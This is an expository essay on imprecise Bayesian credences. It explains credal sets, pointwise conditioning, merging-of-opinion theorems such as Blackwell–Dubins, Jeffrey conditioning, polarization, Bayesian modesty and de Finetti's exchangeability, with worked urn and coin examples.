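# Does More Evidence Make Imprecise Credences Precise?

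## Sets of probabilities and what it means for them to shrink

A credence is a degree of belief, a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that models belief with probability theory, traditionally holds that a rational agent has one exact credence in every proposition the agent can entertain, and that these credences together form a probability function. Some philosophers and statisticians think this requirement is too strict. Mahtani, in *Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the example of predicting, years in advance, whether it will snow in London on New Year's Day 2026. Snow seems unlikely, far from impossible, and more likely than on Midsummer's Day, but no particular number seems right. An agent might instead have a credence of 0.1 to 0.4. Philosophers call such a credence imprecise, and a single-number credence precise or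 sharp.

Mathematicians have proved that, under some conditions, more evidence makes an imprecise credence precise, as one would expect if the credence was imprecise because the evidence was thin. Under other conditions, the range of probabilities stays as wide as it was or grows.

Learning in the Bayesian model follows a fixed rule. An agent who learns some evidence E replaces the old credence in a hypothesis H with the old credence in H conditional on E, which Bayes' rule gives as

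p(H | E) = p(E | H) × p(H) / p(E).

Here p(H) is the prior, the credence in H before learning the evidence E, and p(H | E) is the posterior, the credence in H afterwards. The likelihood, p(E | H), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. If one urn holds 75 black marbles out of a hundred and another holds 25, a black draw has likelihood 0.75 for the first urn and 0.25 for the second, so it favours the first urn by three to one.

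### Three urns

In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder adapts an example that shows why a single probability function can seem like the wrong model. Three urns hold a hundred marbles each. The fifty-fifty urn contains fifty black and fifty white marbles. The agent knows that the unknown-ratio urn contains only black and white marbles, but not how many of each. The agent knows nothing about the colours in the unknown-colours urn. For each urn, what credence should the agent have that a marble drawn at random will be black?

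For the fifty-fifty urn the answer is 0.5. Many people would also answer 0.5 for the unknown-ratio urn, by the principle of indifference, which says to treat the colours equally when there is no reason to favour either. But the principle gives conflicting answers for the unknown-colours urn, yielding 0.5 if the possibilities are "black" and "not black" and 1/11 if they are the eleven basic colour terms of English. The philosopher James Joyce, whose view Vallinder sets out and then criticises, thinks that even the right list of possibilities would not justify an exact number, because any exact number amounts to acting on evidence the agent does not have.

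A related complaint is that a credence of 0.5 for the unknown-ratio urn looks identical to a credence of 0.5 for the fifty-fifty urn, even though we have much more information about the fifty-fifty urn. Joyce calls this a difference in the weight of the evidence rather than its balance. Defenders of precise credences reply that a single probability function does capture the difference, because it determines how far the credence would move after the next draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) grants this reply but notes that it leaves a gap, since many people would rather bet on the fifty-fifty urn, and an agent who maximises expected value with a credence of 0.5 in both cases has no reason to.

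Other philosophers reject the move to sets. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that sets face the same charge of arbitrariness that motivated them. Why should the range for snow stop at 0.4 and not at 0.41? Elga, in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, objects on practical grounds. Suppose an agent is offered two bets, one after the other, on a coin she knows nothing about. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Together they guarantee a gain of 5, but each bet alone has an expected value anywhere from −10 to 15, so an imprecise agent can apparently turn down both. Elga later acknowledged in an erratum that at least one decision rule for imprecise agents forbids turning down both.

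### Credal sets and how they update

A credal set is the set of probability functions that together represent an agent's beliefs. It is often pictured as a committee whose members each have a precise opinion about everything. The agent holds the opinions that all the members share and has no settled view where they disagree. The same set could equally describe several people with precise credences who disagree, so theorems about when different people's opinions merge also bear on a single imprecise agent.

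The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that the credal set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The width is the difference between them. For the fifty-fifty urn, every member of the set gives black a probability of 0.5, so the width is 0. For the other two urns, if the agent's set includes every function that the evidence leaves open, the range for black runs from 0 to 1 and the width is 1. A prior that lets an event's probability be anything between 0 and 1 is called vacuous. Theorists disagree about whether thin evidence obliges an agent to have so wide a range. Mahtani explains that some require imprecision when the evidence does not justify a number, while others only permit it.

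These ranges leave out some of the information in the set. Suppose an urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The ranges for blue and yellow are both 0 to 2/3. But every member of the set gives blue and yellow a combined probability of exactly 2/3, which does not follow from the two ranges alone.

The standard way to update a credal set is pointwise conditioning, which applies Bayes' rule to each member separately and drops any member that assigned probability 0 to the evidence. Statisticians also call it the generalized Bayes rule. Its rivals include Dempster's rule and the geometric rule, both of which *Dynamic Precise and Imprecise Probability Kinematics* (2021) discusses, but most of the philosophical debate assumes pointwise conditioning.

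A small example shows the method at work. Suppose the agent learns that the unknown-ratio urn is either mostly black (75 black marbles) or mostly white (25 black marbles), and has a credal set in which the probability of "mostly black" runs from 0.2 to 0.8. The agent draws a marble, sees that it is black, and puts it back. For the member at 0.2, Bayes' rule gives

(0.75 × 0.2) / (0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 0.15 / 0.35 ≈ 0.43.

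For the member at 0.8, the same calculation gives about 0.92. Further black draws bring the members closer together:

| Draws so far | Probability of "mostly black" | Width | Probability that the next marble is black | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.30 |
| One black | 0.43 to 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.46 to 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Two black | 0.69 to 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.60 to 0.74 | 0.14 |
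| Five black | 0.98 to 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.74 to 0.75 | 0.01 |

After five black draws, the agent's forecast for the next marble is nearly precise but far from certain, since every probability function in the set still gives white about a one-in-four chance. The narrowing depends on both the marbles drawn and the starting range. One black marble followed by one white one would return the range for "mostly black" to exactly 0.2 to 0.8. A starting range of 0 to 1 would not have changed at all.

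### Three ways to be more precise

In the urn example, everything narrows together. In general, "more precise" can mean at least three things, and they can come apart.

In the simplest sense, a credal set shrinks when its width for one event, such as black on the next draw, gets smaller. A more demanding standard covers all events at once. The total variation distance between two probability functions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, and the diameter of a credal set is the largest such distance between any two of its members. The diameter is therefore also the largest width of any event, so if it falls to 0.01, no event has a width greater than 0.01.

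Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, show with small examples that width and diameter can behave differently. Suppose there are four possible states of the world and two probability functions. One assigns the states 0.05, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.45, in that order, and the other assigns 0.45, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.05. Both give probability 0.5 to the event that one of the first two states is actual, so its width is 0. The agent then learns that either the first or the fourth state is actual. The event's probability becomes 0.1 on one function and 0.9 on the other, so its width rises from 0 to 0.8. It would have risen by the same amount had the agent learned the opposite, which makes this a case of what theorists call dilation. The diameter, however, is 0.8 both before and after the agent learns this. The two functions already differed by 0.8 on some events, and the evidence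 made them differ by as much on an event where they had agreed.

Stewart and Nielsen also construct the reverse case. One function now assigns the four states 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, and the other assigns them 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, so the diameter is 0.1. If the agent learns that one of the first two states is actual, the diameter grows to about 0.167, and if the agent learns that neither is, it grows to about 0.107. It grows in both cases even though no event's range of probabilities widens at both ends under both results, because the functions differ on different events depending on the evidence.

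Machine learning researchers, who use credal sets to represent a model's uncertainty, face the same choice of how to measure a set's size. González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, measure epistemic uncertainty, the part due to limited knowledge rather than randomness in the data, as half the largest distance between any two members of the set. Volume is another option, but *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure* (2023) finds that it works well for two possible outcomes and less well for more. One reason is that with three outcomes, a credal set can be a long line segment, which has no area even though its endpoints assign very different probabilities.

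The third standard is practical. An agent who has to act may not care how wide a range is if the same option is best under every probability in the set. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, considers a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. The options include a bet that pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, a bet that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and a hedge that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The tails bet has the highest expected payoff when the probability of heads is below 0.4, the hedge when it is between 0.4 and 2/3, and the heads bet when it is above 2/3. The credal set includes probabilities in all three ranges, so no single option is best under every probability in the set.

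Suppose that evidence narrows the range to between 0.45 and 0.60. The range is still 0.15 wide, but the hedge is now the best option on every probability in it. The agent is effectively sharp, meaning that for this decision they might as well have a precise credence. If the evidence instead leaves a range of 0.39 to 0.41, the range is much narrower, but the agent is not effectively sharp, because the best option changes at a point inside it. Effective sharpness thus depends on the stakes and the available options as well as on the evidence.

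It is also different from having a rule that picks an option. Under Γ-maximin, an agent chooses the option whose lowest expected payoff across the set is highest. In Troffaes's example, the agent chooses a further option, a guaranteed 2.35, which doesn't have the highest expected payoff under any member of the set. An agent who follows Γ-maximin can usually decide even in complete ignorance, so decisive behaviour is poor evidence that a credal set has shrunk.

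### Observable events and hidden quantities

It also matters whether the credences are about something the agent can observe. The colour of the next marble is observable, because the agent can draw it and look. Whether the composition of the urn is observable depends on how the agent draws. If the agent draws marbles without putting them back, the hundredth draw settles the composition, and before then any claim about the composition is a prediction about the marbles still in the urn. *A general framework for probabilistic model uncertainty* (2024) traces this way of reading claims about finite populations to a 1965 paper by Roberts. If the agent returns each marble after looking at it, however, no finite number of draws settles the composition. It is then a hidden quantity that the agent can only infer, like the bias of a coin.

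Bruno de Finetti thought that probabilities belong only to observable events. As Fortini and Petrone (2024) describe his view in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, hidden quantities are a tool for getting from past observations to predictions of future ones. Whether or not he was right, a credal set can be precise about an observable event and imprecise about a hidden quantity. In an example from Joyce, which Vallinder also discusses, someone picks a coin at random from an urn of biased coins. The agent does not know the biases, but does know that for every coin with a given bias towards heads there is another with the same bias towards tails. By symmetry, every member of the credal set gives heads a probability of exactly 0.5 on the first toss. But the members' probabilities for the hypothesis that the coin lands heads more than 90% of the time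 range from 0 to 0.5.

That disagreement soon extends to observable events. If the first toss lands heads, a member that put most of its probability on the coin being close to fair still gives heads about 0.5 on the second toss, while one that put most of its probability on extreme biases, in either direction, now gives it nearly 1. The agent began with a precise forecast for the second toss, and after one piece of relevant evidence that forecast ranges from about 0.5 to nearly 1.

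More tosses might bring these members back together, as the black draws did in the urn example, but they might not. Suppose an agent starts with a credal set and conditions every member on a growing body of evidence. When does the set shrink toward a single probability function? Does it do so for every event, only for the next observation, or only as far as the agent's choices require?

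## When shared evidence makes opinions merge

Suppose an agent knows that a coin's chance of landing heads is either 0.6 or 0.4, and her credal set contains probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9 that it is 0.6. Heads is 1.5 times as likely if the chance is 0.6 as if it is 0.4, and the reverse is true for tails, so each head multiplies the odds on 0.6 by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. If 100 tosses produce 60 heads, every member's odds grow by a factor of 1.5 to the 20th power, or about 3,325. The member that began at 0.1 ends at 0.9973 and the member that began at 0.9 ends at 0.99997, so the width falls from 0.8 to about 0.003.

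In 1954, L. J. Savage showed that shared evidence makes opinions merge under two conditions, which *An Approach to Consensus and Certainty with Increasing Evidence* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) sets out. First, the agents must agree from the start on which hypotheses have probability 0. Second, they must agree on the likelihoods for a series of observations that are independent and identically distributed given each hypothesis, and these likelihoods must differ between hypotheses. The coin example meets both conditions. But the members of a credal set may also disagree about likelihoods, or have opinions that no short list of hypotheses captures. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins found a much more general condition.

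### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Suppose two agents, with probability functions P and Q, watch the same endless series of observations. Both assign probabilities to every event that the whole series would settle, such as whether the third toss of a coin lands heads or whether the long-run frequency of heads is 0.6. Their opinions merge if the total variation distance between their updated probability functions goes to zero. Q gives probability 1 to merging if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, which means that Q gives probability 0 to every event to which P gives probability 0. If P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q, then P gives probability 1 to merging too. This theorem assumes that probabilities are countably additive, which means that the probability that one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities.

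Absolute continuity allows the agents to start far apart. As Nielsen and Stewart point out in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, one agent can give an event a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. The condition fails if one agent gives the event a probability of one in a million and the other gives it zero.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture on the theorem, gives a proof that shows why this works. Let Z<sub>n</sub> be the probability that Q gave to the first n observations, divided by the probability that P gave to them. By P's reckoning, the expected value of this ratio after the next observation always equals its present value. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, and a theorem of Joseph Doob's guarantees that a martingale that cannot fall below zero settles down to a finite limit with probability 1. Absolute continuity ensures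 that the limit, Z, is positive with probability 1 according to Q. Bayes' rule then gives the total variation distance after n observations as

d<sub>n</sub> = E<sub>P</sub>[ |Z − Z<sub>n</sub>| given the first n observations ] / (2 Z<sub>n</sub>).

The numerator is the expected size, under P, of the remaining change in the ratio. It goes to zero as the ratio converges, while the denominator approaches a positive number, so the distance goes to zero.

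In the coin example, let P be the member that began at 0.1 and Q the member that began at 0.9. The ratio starts at 1. If the coin's chance of heads is 0.6, the ratio approaches 9, and after 60 heads in 100 tosses it is already 8.98. The formula then gives a distance of about 0.003, the same as the width. The ratio has almost stopped moving because P and Q now give nearly the same probabilities to future tosses. If their forecasts still differed greatly, future tosses would keep changing the ratio.

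Doob's theorem also applies to a single agent. An agent's probability for an event is a martingale, so the agent expects it to converge. If the observations eventually decide the event, the agent assigns probability 1 to this limit being 1 if the event is true and 0 if it is false. Philosophers call this convergence to the truth. Merging adds that two agents' probabilities get close for all events at once, rather than for each event at its own rate.

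Kalai and Lehrer (1992, published in 1994 as *Weak and strong merging of opinions*) proved that absolute continuity is necessary as well as sufficient for merging. If two agents can learn from the same evidence, and the first assigns probability 1 to merging with the second, then the first agent's probability function must be absolutely continuous with respect to the second's.

They also studied a weaker kind of merging, in which agents come to agree about any fixed number of future observations but may not agree about the whole future. In an example from QuantEcon, two agents expect a series of independent measurements with the same bell-shaped spread. One expects every measurement to average 0, while the other expects the first to average 2, the hundredth 0.2, and the mth 2/√m. After 100 measurements, their forecasts of the next one are only about 0.08 apart in total variation distance,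 and the gap keeps shrinking. Yet the distance between their opinions about the whole future stays at 1, because the small differences together are enough to tell the two views apart with certainty. If the second agent expects averages of 2/m instead, the differences shrink fast enough for the agents to merge fully, and their opinions about the whole future are about 0.08 apart after 100 measurements.

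An agent who only has to act on the next few observations could therefore become effectively sharp without the credal set's diameter ever falling.

### From two opinions to a credal set

A credal set usually has infinitely many members, so the whole set may not shrink even if every pair of members merges, because at each stage some pair might still be far apart. In 1990 Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld gave conditions that rule this out. The set must be closed and convex, meaning that it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. It must have finitely many extreme points, which are the members that are not mixtures of other members, like the corners of a triangle. And all its members must be absolutely continuous with respect to one another. Every member then assigns probability 1 to the diameter of the updated set going to zero.

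Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, explain that the proof starts with the extreme points alone. There are finitely many extreme points, so there are finitely many pairs, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies to each pair. The largest distance between any two extreme points therefore goes to zero.

The next step extends this to the mixtures. Suppose R gives weight α to one extreme point, P₁, and weight 1−α to another, P₂. After evidence E, Bayes' rule gives

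R(A | E) = w P₁(A | E) + (1 − w) P₂(A | E), where w = α P₁(E) / R(E).

The evidence changes the weights, but the result is still a mixture of the updated extreme points. The same holds for mixtures of three or more. Two mixtures are never further apart than the two most distant points they mix, just as two places inside a triangle are never further apart than its two most distant corners. So the greatest distance between the extreme points limits the diameter of the whole set at every stage. In the coin example, tracking the members at 0.1 and 0.9 is enough.

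Any subset of such a set must also shrink, even if the subset is not convex. It also follows, as Schervish and Seidenfeld noted, that an agent could switch from one member to another after each observation, instead of updating the same one throughout, and still end up in agreement with the rest of the set.

Sets of this kind arise naturally when a group pools its opinions. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed that a group whose members disagree should start by adopting all the weighted averages of their probability functions, to avoid prejudging the dispute, and then let evidence narrow them down. Stewart and Nielsen observe that the theorem supports this proposal for any finite group whose members agree on which events have probability 0.

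The requirement of finitely many extreme points is hard to relax. A natural substitute is compactness, which means, roughly, that for any margin of error, finitely many members approximate all the others to within that margin. If the members of a compact set are all absolutely continuous with respect to one another, each pair still merges, but the set as a whole may not, because there may be no stage by which all its members are within, say, 0.01 of one another. Schervish and Seidenfeld proved that compact sets still merge in weaker senses, and that how much consensus is possible depends on the notion of closeness used to define compactness.

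If the coin's credal set contains every probability strictly between 0 and 1, any two members merge, but the set as a whole stays wide. After the 60 heads, a member that began with odds of 1 to 3,325 has only reached 0.5, and others are still close to zero. This set isn't compact, but the problem is the same, since no number of tosses is enough for every member.

In Liang's (2020) *Games of Incomplete Information Played By Statisticians*, a buyer and a seller see the same yes-or-no signals about whether a good is valuable. Each may start with any probability strictly between 0 and 1 that it is, and may think the signals are right with any probability between 1/2 and 1. Whichever of these views they hold, they converge on the truth, so with unlimited data they would agree on the good's value and have no reason to trade. But after any finite number of signals, the permitted opinions still allow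 the buyer to think the good is worth more than its price while the seller thinks it is worth less. Liang shows that if the starting probabilities must lie between 1/4 and 3/4 and the assumed accuracy must be at least 2/3, all the permitted opinions converge together, and enough data makes trade very unlikely.

### Evidence short of certainty

The theorems so far assume that the agent learns each piece of evidence for certain. Often this isn't so. Suppose that the agent with the mostly black or mostly white urn glimpses a marble in poor light and comes away 80% sure that it was black. Richard Jeffrey proposed that the agent should then take a weighted average of the two probabilities that certain evidence would have produced:

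new p(H) = 0.8 × p(H | black) + 0.2 × p(H | white).

This rule is known as Jeffrey conditioning. If the range for "mostly black" starts as 0.2 to 0.8, the rule changes it to about 0.36 to 0.85. Seeing a black marble clearly would change it to about 0.43 to 0.92.

Stewart and Nielsen prove that credal sets of the kind Schervish and Seidenfeld described also shrink under Jeffrey conditioning. They build on a result by Simon Huttegger for pairs of opinions. The proof is harder than the one for evidence learned with certainty, because Jeffrey conditioning can make a convex set non-convex.

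It also needs more assumptions. All members of the set must assign the same new probabilities to the evidence, such as the 80% above. These probabilities must form a martingale, so that the agent does not expect them to drift in a known direction. Events that were very unlikely beforehand must also remain very unlikely throughout. The first assumption is important because members that assigned different new probabilities after the same glimpse would not share evidence in the relevant sense.

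Under Jeffrey conditioning, the agent can also become precise without becoming certain. With certain evidence, the members agree in the long run because they all approach 0 or 1 on every event the observations settle. With uncertain evidence, a range of 0.1 to 0.9 might instead shrink to the single value 0.8 and stay there.

### How fast, and about what

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem gives no rate of convergence. QuantEcon calculates the distances between the opinions of two agents, a sceptic and an optimist, who disagree about a coin. The sceptic's initial expected chance of heads is 0.11 and the optimist's is 0.89, though neither rules out any value between 0 and 1. The coin's actual chance of heads is 0.65.

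| Tosses | Gap between forecasts for the next toss | Average distance over all future events |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.064 | 0.519 |
| 500 | 0.014 | 0.255 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.183 |
| 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.058 |

After 100 tosses, the two agents nearly agree about the next toss but still disagree widely about some longer-run events, such as whether the frequency of heads will settle above a particular value. The gap between their forecasts for the next toss shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of tosses. The overall distance between their opinions shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of that number, so halving it takes four times as many tosses.

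The theorem does not strictly apply to this coin. Both agents spread their probability smoothly over all possible chances, so both assign probability 0 to the long-run frequency being exactly 0.65. A series of tosses with that frequency is therefore one of the theorem's exceptions. The agents' opinions still merge, but this follows from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which shows that both updated opinions about the coin approach the same bell curve.

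The theorem does apply if the coin's chance of heads is drawn at random from the sceptic's prior. Across 80 such simulated series, the average distance was still 0.30 after 2,000 tosses. The distance shrank most slowly for coins that almost never landed heads, which the optimist had considered extremely unlikely.

The distance does not have to fall steadily, either. QuantEcon describes two agents who begin 0.2 apart and will receive two pieces of evidence, the second of which will settle everything. One agent expects the first piece to increase the distance to 0.23 on average, and the other expects an average increase to 0.30.

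Convergence can be much slower when there is more to learn. In another example from Liang, a good is valuable if each of its attributes falls within a certain range, but the agents do not know the ranges and may have any prior over them. They learn by observing other goods and their values. If goods have ten attributes and the agents observe twenty goods, there is a 99% chance that a buyer and a seller could still disagree enough to trade. For any fixed number of observed goods, this chance approaches 100% as the number of attributes grows.

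The theorem also covers only events that the observations would eventually settle. Two agents' opinions about future tosses might merge completely while one thinks a worn mould made the coin biased and the other blames a forger. If the tosses provide no evidence about the cause, that disagreement can last however many tosses they observe.

### When opinions polarize

Nielsen and Stewart argue that rational people who share evidence need not come to agree, though some authors have taken merging theorems to show that they must. They argue this first for finite amounts of evidence. In one of their examples, two experts forecast an election with four candidates, the first two from one party and the last two from another.

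| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 | First party wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5/12 |
| Second expert | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 7/12 |

Both experts then learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won their primaries. The first expert's probability that the first party wins falls to 1/3, and the second expert's rises to 2/3. Neither has made a mistake. The first expert thinks the first party has picked its weaker candidate, and the second thinks it has picked the strongest candidate in the race. Evidence drives two agents apart in this way when one thinks the evidence is more likely if the event is true and the other thinks it is less likely. If the experts are two members of one agent's credal set, the news has doubled the width from 1/6 to 1/3.

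Such cases are compatible with merging in the long run, but Nielsen and Stewart's second argument concerns what happens in the long run when absolute continuity only partly holds. They assume that the evidence eventually settles every event and that Q gives positive probability to every finite series of observations to which P does. Any P can then be split into a part with weight δ that is absolutely continuous with respect to Q and a part with weight 1−δ that is concentrated on events to which Q gives probability 0. They prove that P gives probability δ to merging with Q and probability 1−δ to polarizing, which means that the total variation distance goes to its maximum of 1. P therefore gives probability 0 to the opinions settling in between. They call this result the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law.

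In an exercise from QuantEcon, one agent thinks that a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, and another thinks that it could be anything from 0 to 0.5. Each spreads probability evenly over that range. Neither considers any finite series of tosses impossible, but the first agent gives a probability of 1/2 to chances that the second rules out, so δ is 1/2. The second agent is certain from the start that their opinions will merge. They do if the coin's chance of heads is 0.3. If it is 0.7, the first agent's forecast for the next toss approaches 0.7 while the second's settles near 0.5, and the distance between their opinions goes to 1.

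How much this matters depends on whether we should expect rational agents to satisfy absolute continuity. Nielsen and Stewart think we shouldn't. They argue that there is no good way to choose the probability function that everyone's opinions should be absolutely continuous with respect to. Telling agents never to give probability 0 to anything possible doesn't help, because an agent with opinions about a continuous quantity, such as the exact length of a boxing match, has to give probability 0 to some possible values. The philosopher John Earman suggested that agreement on what has probability 0 might be part of what makes a group of researchers a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this makes agreement within such communities true by definition, and leaves open how often real groups of researchers qualify.

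The same problem arises within a single credal set. An agent who adopts a set to avoid unjustified assumptions has little reason to include only functions that agree about what is impossible. Contamination sets, for example, allow a small share of the probability to be assigned anywhere, so they typically include pairs of functions that violate the condition.

### Is it immodest to expect convergence?

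Even when absolute continuity holds, the theorems guarantee merging only "almost surely", meaning with probability 1 according to the agents themselves. In 1980, Clark Glymour made a similar complaint about convergence to the truth. He wrote that the theorem shows only that rational Bayesians are certain they will find the truth, not that they will find it.

Gordon Belot turned this complaint into an argument against Bayesianism in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013). He considers an agent who sees an endless series of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and wonders whether the whole series has some property. The agent is open-minded, in the sense that whatever the digits so far, some continuation would put the agent's probability for the property above 1/2 and another would put it below 1/2. Alternating between such continuations produces a series that makes the agent's opinion swing back and forth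 forever.

Belot shows that such failures are typical in a topological sense. The series on which the agent succeeds form a meagre set, which is negligible by a standard that does not depend on anyone's probabilities. Yet the agent must give failure a probability of 0. Belot concludes that Bayesianism forbids a reasonable modesty about one's own prospects of success.

Adam Elga replied in *Bayesian Humility* (2016) that the argument depends on countable additivity. Some Bayesians, including Bruno de Finetti, reject that assumption and require only that probabilities add up for finitely many events. Elga shows that agents who meet only this weaker requirement can strongly doubt that they will converge to the truth.

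This reply creates a problem for anyone who hopes that evidence will make credences precise. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni 2014) shows that the Blackwell–Dubins theorem can fail without countable additivity. An opinion can then be a mixture of two others that agree about every finite series of observations but disagree about the infinite long run. No amount of data favours one of the two over the other, so the mixture never merges with either, even though both are absolutely continuous with respect to it. The agents Elga describes can therefore be modest about convergence, but they have no general guarantee that their opinions will merge.

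In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018), Jessi Cisewski, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues instead rejected Belot's standard of modesty. In a topologically typical sequence of zeros and ones, the frequency of ones never converges. An agent who treated meagre sets as negligible would therefore have to be certain in advance that observed frequencies will not converge, and such certainty is immodest. They think modesty should mean being willing to let shared evidence resolve disagreements, as it does when opinions merge. Nielsen and Stewart ask which priors this standard covers, how much evidence it allows for, and whether agreement has to be certain or only almost certain.

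Cisewski and colleagues make a good case against the topological standard, but Glymour's point holds despite it. A probability of 1 is still the agent's own probability, so it gives no independent assurance to someone who doubts the agent's prior.

In *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, Vovk (2018) avoids relying on anyone's prior. He imagines two forecasters who announce probabilities for each observation before it occurs. Two sceptics each bet against one of the forecasters at that forecaster's odds, never risking more than they have. If a sceptic's capital grows enormously, the opposing forecaster's probabilities were bad. Vovk proves that if the second forecaster never rules out a result the first considers possible, the sceptics have a joint strategy that makes at least one of them infinitely rich unless the forecasts come together. The theorem holds for every series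 of observations, with no exceptions, even of probability 0.

Vovk's strategy also gives exact figures for finite amounts of data. Suppose one forecaster always announces a 0.6 chance of heads and the other 0.4. The strategy multiplies the product of the sceptics' capitals by 1/0.96 on every toss, however the coin lands, so at least one sceptic has multiplied their capital by at least 7.7 after 100 tosses and by at least about 27,000 after 500.

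If two members of a credal set keep making clearly different forecasts, the evidence will eventually count heavily against at least one of them. But pointwise conditioning removes a member only if it gave the evidence a probability of 0, however bad its forecasts have been.

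## What repeated observations can teach: exchangeability and stationarity

The merging results for a coin assumed that every toss has the same, possibly unknown, chance of heads. An agent needs some such link between past and future to learn from repeated observations, since otherwise a thousand tosses could be irrelevant to the next one. In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti showed that the link follows from a seemingly much weaker judgement.

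### From symmetry to a fixed chance

An agent who judges that the order of the observations makes no difference has an exchangeable probability function, one that gives the same probability to any two sequences that differ only in their order. For example, two heads followed by a tail is as probable as a tail followed by two heads. The tosses need not be independent, so the agent may well expect heads more strongly after a run of heads.

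De Finetti's theorem concerns sequences that could go on forever. For coin tosses, a probability function P is exchangeable if and only if there is a distribution μ over the numbers θ between 0 and 1 such that, for every sequence of n tosses with h heads,

P(sequence) = ∫ θ<sup>h</sup> (1 − θ)<sup>n−h</sup> dμ(θ).

The expression inside the integral is the probability of the sequence for a coin whose chance of heads is θ. The integral averages this probability over the possible values of θ, weighted by μ. An agent who thinks order is irrelevant therefore has the same probabilities as someone who thinks the coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads.

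Such an agent must also be certain that the frequency of heads will settle at θ. The agent then learns by updating μ with Bayes' rule. If μ is initially uniform between 0 and 1, the agent's probability of heads on the next toss after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2), or about 0.598 after 60 heads in 100 tosses.

The requirement that the sequence could go on forever matters. Suppose an urn holds one black and one white marble, and the agent draws both without putting the first one back. The two possible orders are equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable. But the agent can't draw the same colour twice, and no fixed chance of black could rule that out. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (De Cooman, Quaeghebeur and Miranda, 2008) extends de Finetti's results to imprecise probabilities. In this version too, a finite exchangeable sequence behaves like draws without replacement from an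 urn of unknown composition, and an endless one like draws with replacement.

### No evidence of a difference

On one view, an agent should regard observations as exchangeable whenever she has no information that distinguishes one from another. The statistician Peter Walley objected that this conflates what he called symmetry of evidence, where the agent has no reason to think that the trials differ, with evidence of symmetry, where she has reason to think that they are alike.

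*Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry* (De Cooman and Miranda 2008) applies the distinction to a single coin toss. An agent who knows nothing about the coin is undecided between a bet on heads and the same bet on tails, while an agent who knows the coin is perfectly balanced is indifferent. A precise credence of 1/2 in both cases would hide this difference, as it would with the unknown-ratio and fifty-fifty urns.

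The distinction matters more for a series of trials. *Symmetry of evidence without evidence of symmetry* (Epstein and Seo, 2010) gives an example in which different people toss the same coin. The agent thinks the result depends partly on each person's technique, which she does not understand. She has no reason to treat the first toss differently from the second, but she also has no good reason to think that the chance of heads is the same for both.

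A credal set can represent this state of mind. Suppose one member gives heads a chance of 0.6 on the first toss and 0.4 on the second, and the other member does the reverse. Swapping the tosses turns each member into the other and leaves the set unchanged, so the set is symmetric although neither member is exchangeable. A set with only one member is symmetric only if that member is exchangeable, so an agent with precise credences cannot respect the symmetry of her evidence without also treating the trials as alike.

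The two attitudes lead to different bets. Suppose the agent thinks that the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chooses by Γ-maximin, the rule that maximises the lowest expected payoff. One bet pays 10 if the first toss lands heads and the second lands tails. A second bet pays 10 for the opposite order, and a third pays 5 for either order. If both tosses have the same unknown chance of heads, the lowest expected payoff of each bet is 2.4. If the chance may differ between tosses, it falls to 1.6 for the first two bets, because the chances may favour the wrong order. It stays at 2.4 for the third, which pays for either order. Epstein and Seo take a preference for the third bet as a sign that the agent suspects the trials differ.

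They also have practical cases in mind. Economists who study growth often treat countries as repeated trials of one statistical model. The economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf criticised this practice because countries may differ in ways that no one has thought to include in the model.

### Two generalizations of de Finetti's theorem

Epstein and Seo generalize de Finetti's theorem to credal sets in two ways. In the first, every member of the set is exchangeable, so each member corresponds to a distribution μ over the coin's fixed chance, and the agent has a set of these distributions instead of one. She has no precise credences about what the chance is, but she is certain that it is the same on every toss. The merging examples were of this kind, so her range of credences for the next toss can shrink to a single number.

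The second generalization replaces the single chance with an interval of chances. If the interval is 0.6 to 0.7, the chance of heads on any toss could be anywhere in that range and can differ from toss to toss. The agent has a single distribution μ over the possible intervals. The tosses are indistinguishable because the same interval applies to all of them, but they need not be identical.

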